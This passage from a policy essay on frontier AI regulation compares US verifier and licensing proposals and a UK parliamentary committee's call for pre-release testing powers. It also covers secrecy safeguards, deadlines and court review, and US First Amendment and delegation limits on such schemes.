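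Both plans set general rules for becoming a verifier, and the verifier then judges each developer or model separately. Private verifiers can pay more than the government, which may help them hire people who understand frontier models. Having several verifiers would also make it harder for an official or politician who disliked a developer to shut it out.

But if developers can choose their verifiers, a verifier could attract clients by being easy to satisfy, much as New Jersey earned incorporation fees by making its corporation law attractive to the companies it was supposed to control. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If a verifier has four clients that pay equal fees, offending one of them puts a quarter of its income at risk. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can lose one much more easily.

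The bill's sponsors evidently foresaw the problem, because the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry. These reports could expose a bad verifier but would not change who pays the verifiers. Congress could go further and have the government assign verifiers to developers, for the same reason that inspectors wanted the FDA to stop letting branch chiefs choose who reviewed each generic drug.

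### Britain's committee and the fear of losing access

Expert testers at Britain's AI Security Institute have found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But the institute has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

In November 2026 the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed to change this. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British law. Some would be filled by general rules, such as mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better redress for people whom AI harms. Separately from the list, the committee suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Other gaps concern particular models. Britain has no legal power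 to demand access to a model for testing or to restrict or halt its deployment, and it doesn't require evidence of safety before release. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as the publication of weights, and these are the right place for the strictest check.

The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers and industry. This would separate the Institute's testers from the people who decide. A company could ask a British court to review a decision against it, but judges in such cases mainly consider whether officials acted lawfully and rationally, and rarely whether they were right about the model.

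Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the committee in a letter of 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced four principles, one of which was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. The committee's chair, who published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne 2026), thought the principles echoed the committee's report.

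Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it acted alone, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also feared that a new regulator could end the Institute's early access to American models. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

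Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would have affected only 4 percent of releases. But Britain has fewer customers than the EU, so a developer would lose less by leaving, and a delay to the strongest model could matter more than delays to several minor ones.

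The concern about the Institute is more convincing. A developer may hesitate to show an unfinished model to testers whose findings could lead to a ban. If the law required access only from developers that wanted to sell in Britain, the Institute might get models only just before their British launch and lose the earlier, informal access it has now. But Britain could lose access even without a law. Lutnick's order in June barred every foreign national from using Fable, and British customers lost the model even though their government had done nothing to discourage its developer.

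The government's position is also less consistent than Reynolds suggested. In October it had proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, and penalize those that refused. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it could apply to a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model. That would give officials much of the access the committee wanted, but through a law on critical infrastructure and with what Smith calls very broad discretion.

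### Safeguards when the evidence is secret

Critics of the 2026 clearances want any power over individual models to come with published criteria, deadlines, disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule officials. These safeguards would have made favouritism harder in New York's legislature and the FDA's generic-drug office. Decisions about frontier models are harder to open to public scrutiny because some of the evidence is dangerous to publish.

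Officials can publish their criteria while keeping the tests secret. A developer could know that officials will test whether its model helps people attack power grids, and what happens if it fails, without seeing the test tasks. The pass mark would also have to stay secret, but officials could deposit it with an inspector general before testing so that they couldn't change it after learning whose model it would affect.

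Deadlines reveal nothing secret, but they need a rule for what happens if officials miss them. If a drug regulator is late, the company must keep waiting. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. Suppose the centre has two teams, each team needs the full 30 days allowed to evaluate one model, and five developers submit models in the same week. Three models could then be released without a finished evaluation. The Institute warns that the requirement's effectiveness depends on the centre's staffing. Automatic release protects developers from officials who stall, but it also lets officials favour a developer by leaving its model until last, so that the deadline passes before the evaluation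 is finished.

Officials can also delay some disclosures. The companies with early access to GPT-5.6 got it only 13 days before everyone else, so publishing their names a month later would have endangered nobody. Details of a jailbreak should stay secret until the developer has fixed it, and perhaps longer if other models have the same weakness.

Courts have some experience with secret evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence in June, which is less than the court required for Ralls. Governments may need secrecy less often than they think. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's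 Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Court relied only on the public record, although the government had also filed classified evidence.

If the secret part is essential, a judge can read it in private. British courts sometimes go further and appoint a special advocate with security clearance, who sees the evidence and argues for the excluded party but generally can't discuss it with that party. This would work poorly for AI models if it shut out the developer's engineers, who may be the only people able to say whether a supposed flaw is real. Clearing a few of them to see the evidence would be better. Even then, a court would need to rule within days to make much difference, but Ralls waited nearly two years.

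A congressional override would be hard to use. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one house. Both houses would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto, so overruling an order that the president supported would usually take a two-thirds majority in each. An expiry date would protect developers better. If a restriction lapsed after 60 days unless officials renewed it with fresh written reasons, a bad order could end even if Congress was slow or divided. The commerce secretary could still renew the restriction on a model that remained dangerous.

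### Free speech and delegation

The First Amendment could limit any American licensing scheme, because courts are most suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish encryption software, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

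Model weights are a harder case because, although researchers learn from them and share them, nobody reads billions of numbers as they would read a program. A model's answers look more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A ban on publishing weights would probably face a stronger challenge than a rule on how a company guards them, because publication is closer to what the mathematician wanted to do.

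If the First Amendment does apply, the case law favours narrow standards and quick decisions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a state board's approval before a film could be shown. It held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, may delay a film only briefly, and must leave the final decision to a court that acts promptly. In 1988 the Court also rejected an Ohio city's rule that gave its mayor about as much discretion over newspaper racks as Mississippi's governor once had over new companies. The mayor could refuse permits or grant them on whatever terms he thought necessary.

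Courts are less strict about permits unrelated to what someone says. A test of whether a model helps people make pathogens would have a fair chance of surviving in court, since it concerns a dangerous ability and the government has a very strong reason for it. A rule like China's against "harming the national image" would almost certainly fail. Jayapal's proposed ban on chatbots that push eating disorder content falls between these two, because it aims to protect children but would require officials to judge what a chatbot says.

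When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must also provide an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, but the Supreme Court has rarely found that a law failed this test. When the Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it had not struck down a law for giving an agency too much discretion since 1935. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk is far more definite than many standards the Court has accepted.

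The Constitution may also limit how much power a law can give private verifiers. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. The Court upheld the telephone programme partly because the private company that helped to run it answered to a federal agency, which made the final decisions. A verifier could therefore probably inspect developers and recommend action, as long as a federal official could overrule it. That official would need enough expertise to tell when the verifier was wrong.

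Jayapal's largest charters would avoid the delegation problem, since Congress would decide on them itself. Many states adopted general bans on special charters in the nineteenth century, but the federal Constitution has none. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and a successor in 1816, and the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to do so in 1819. In 1832 President Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the second bank's charter, and it expired in 1836.
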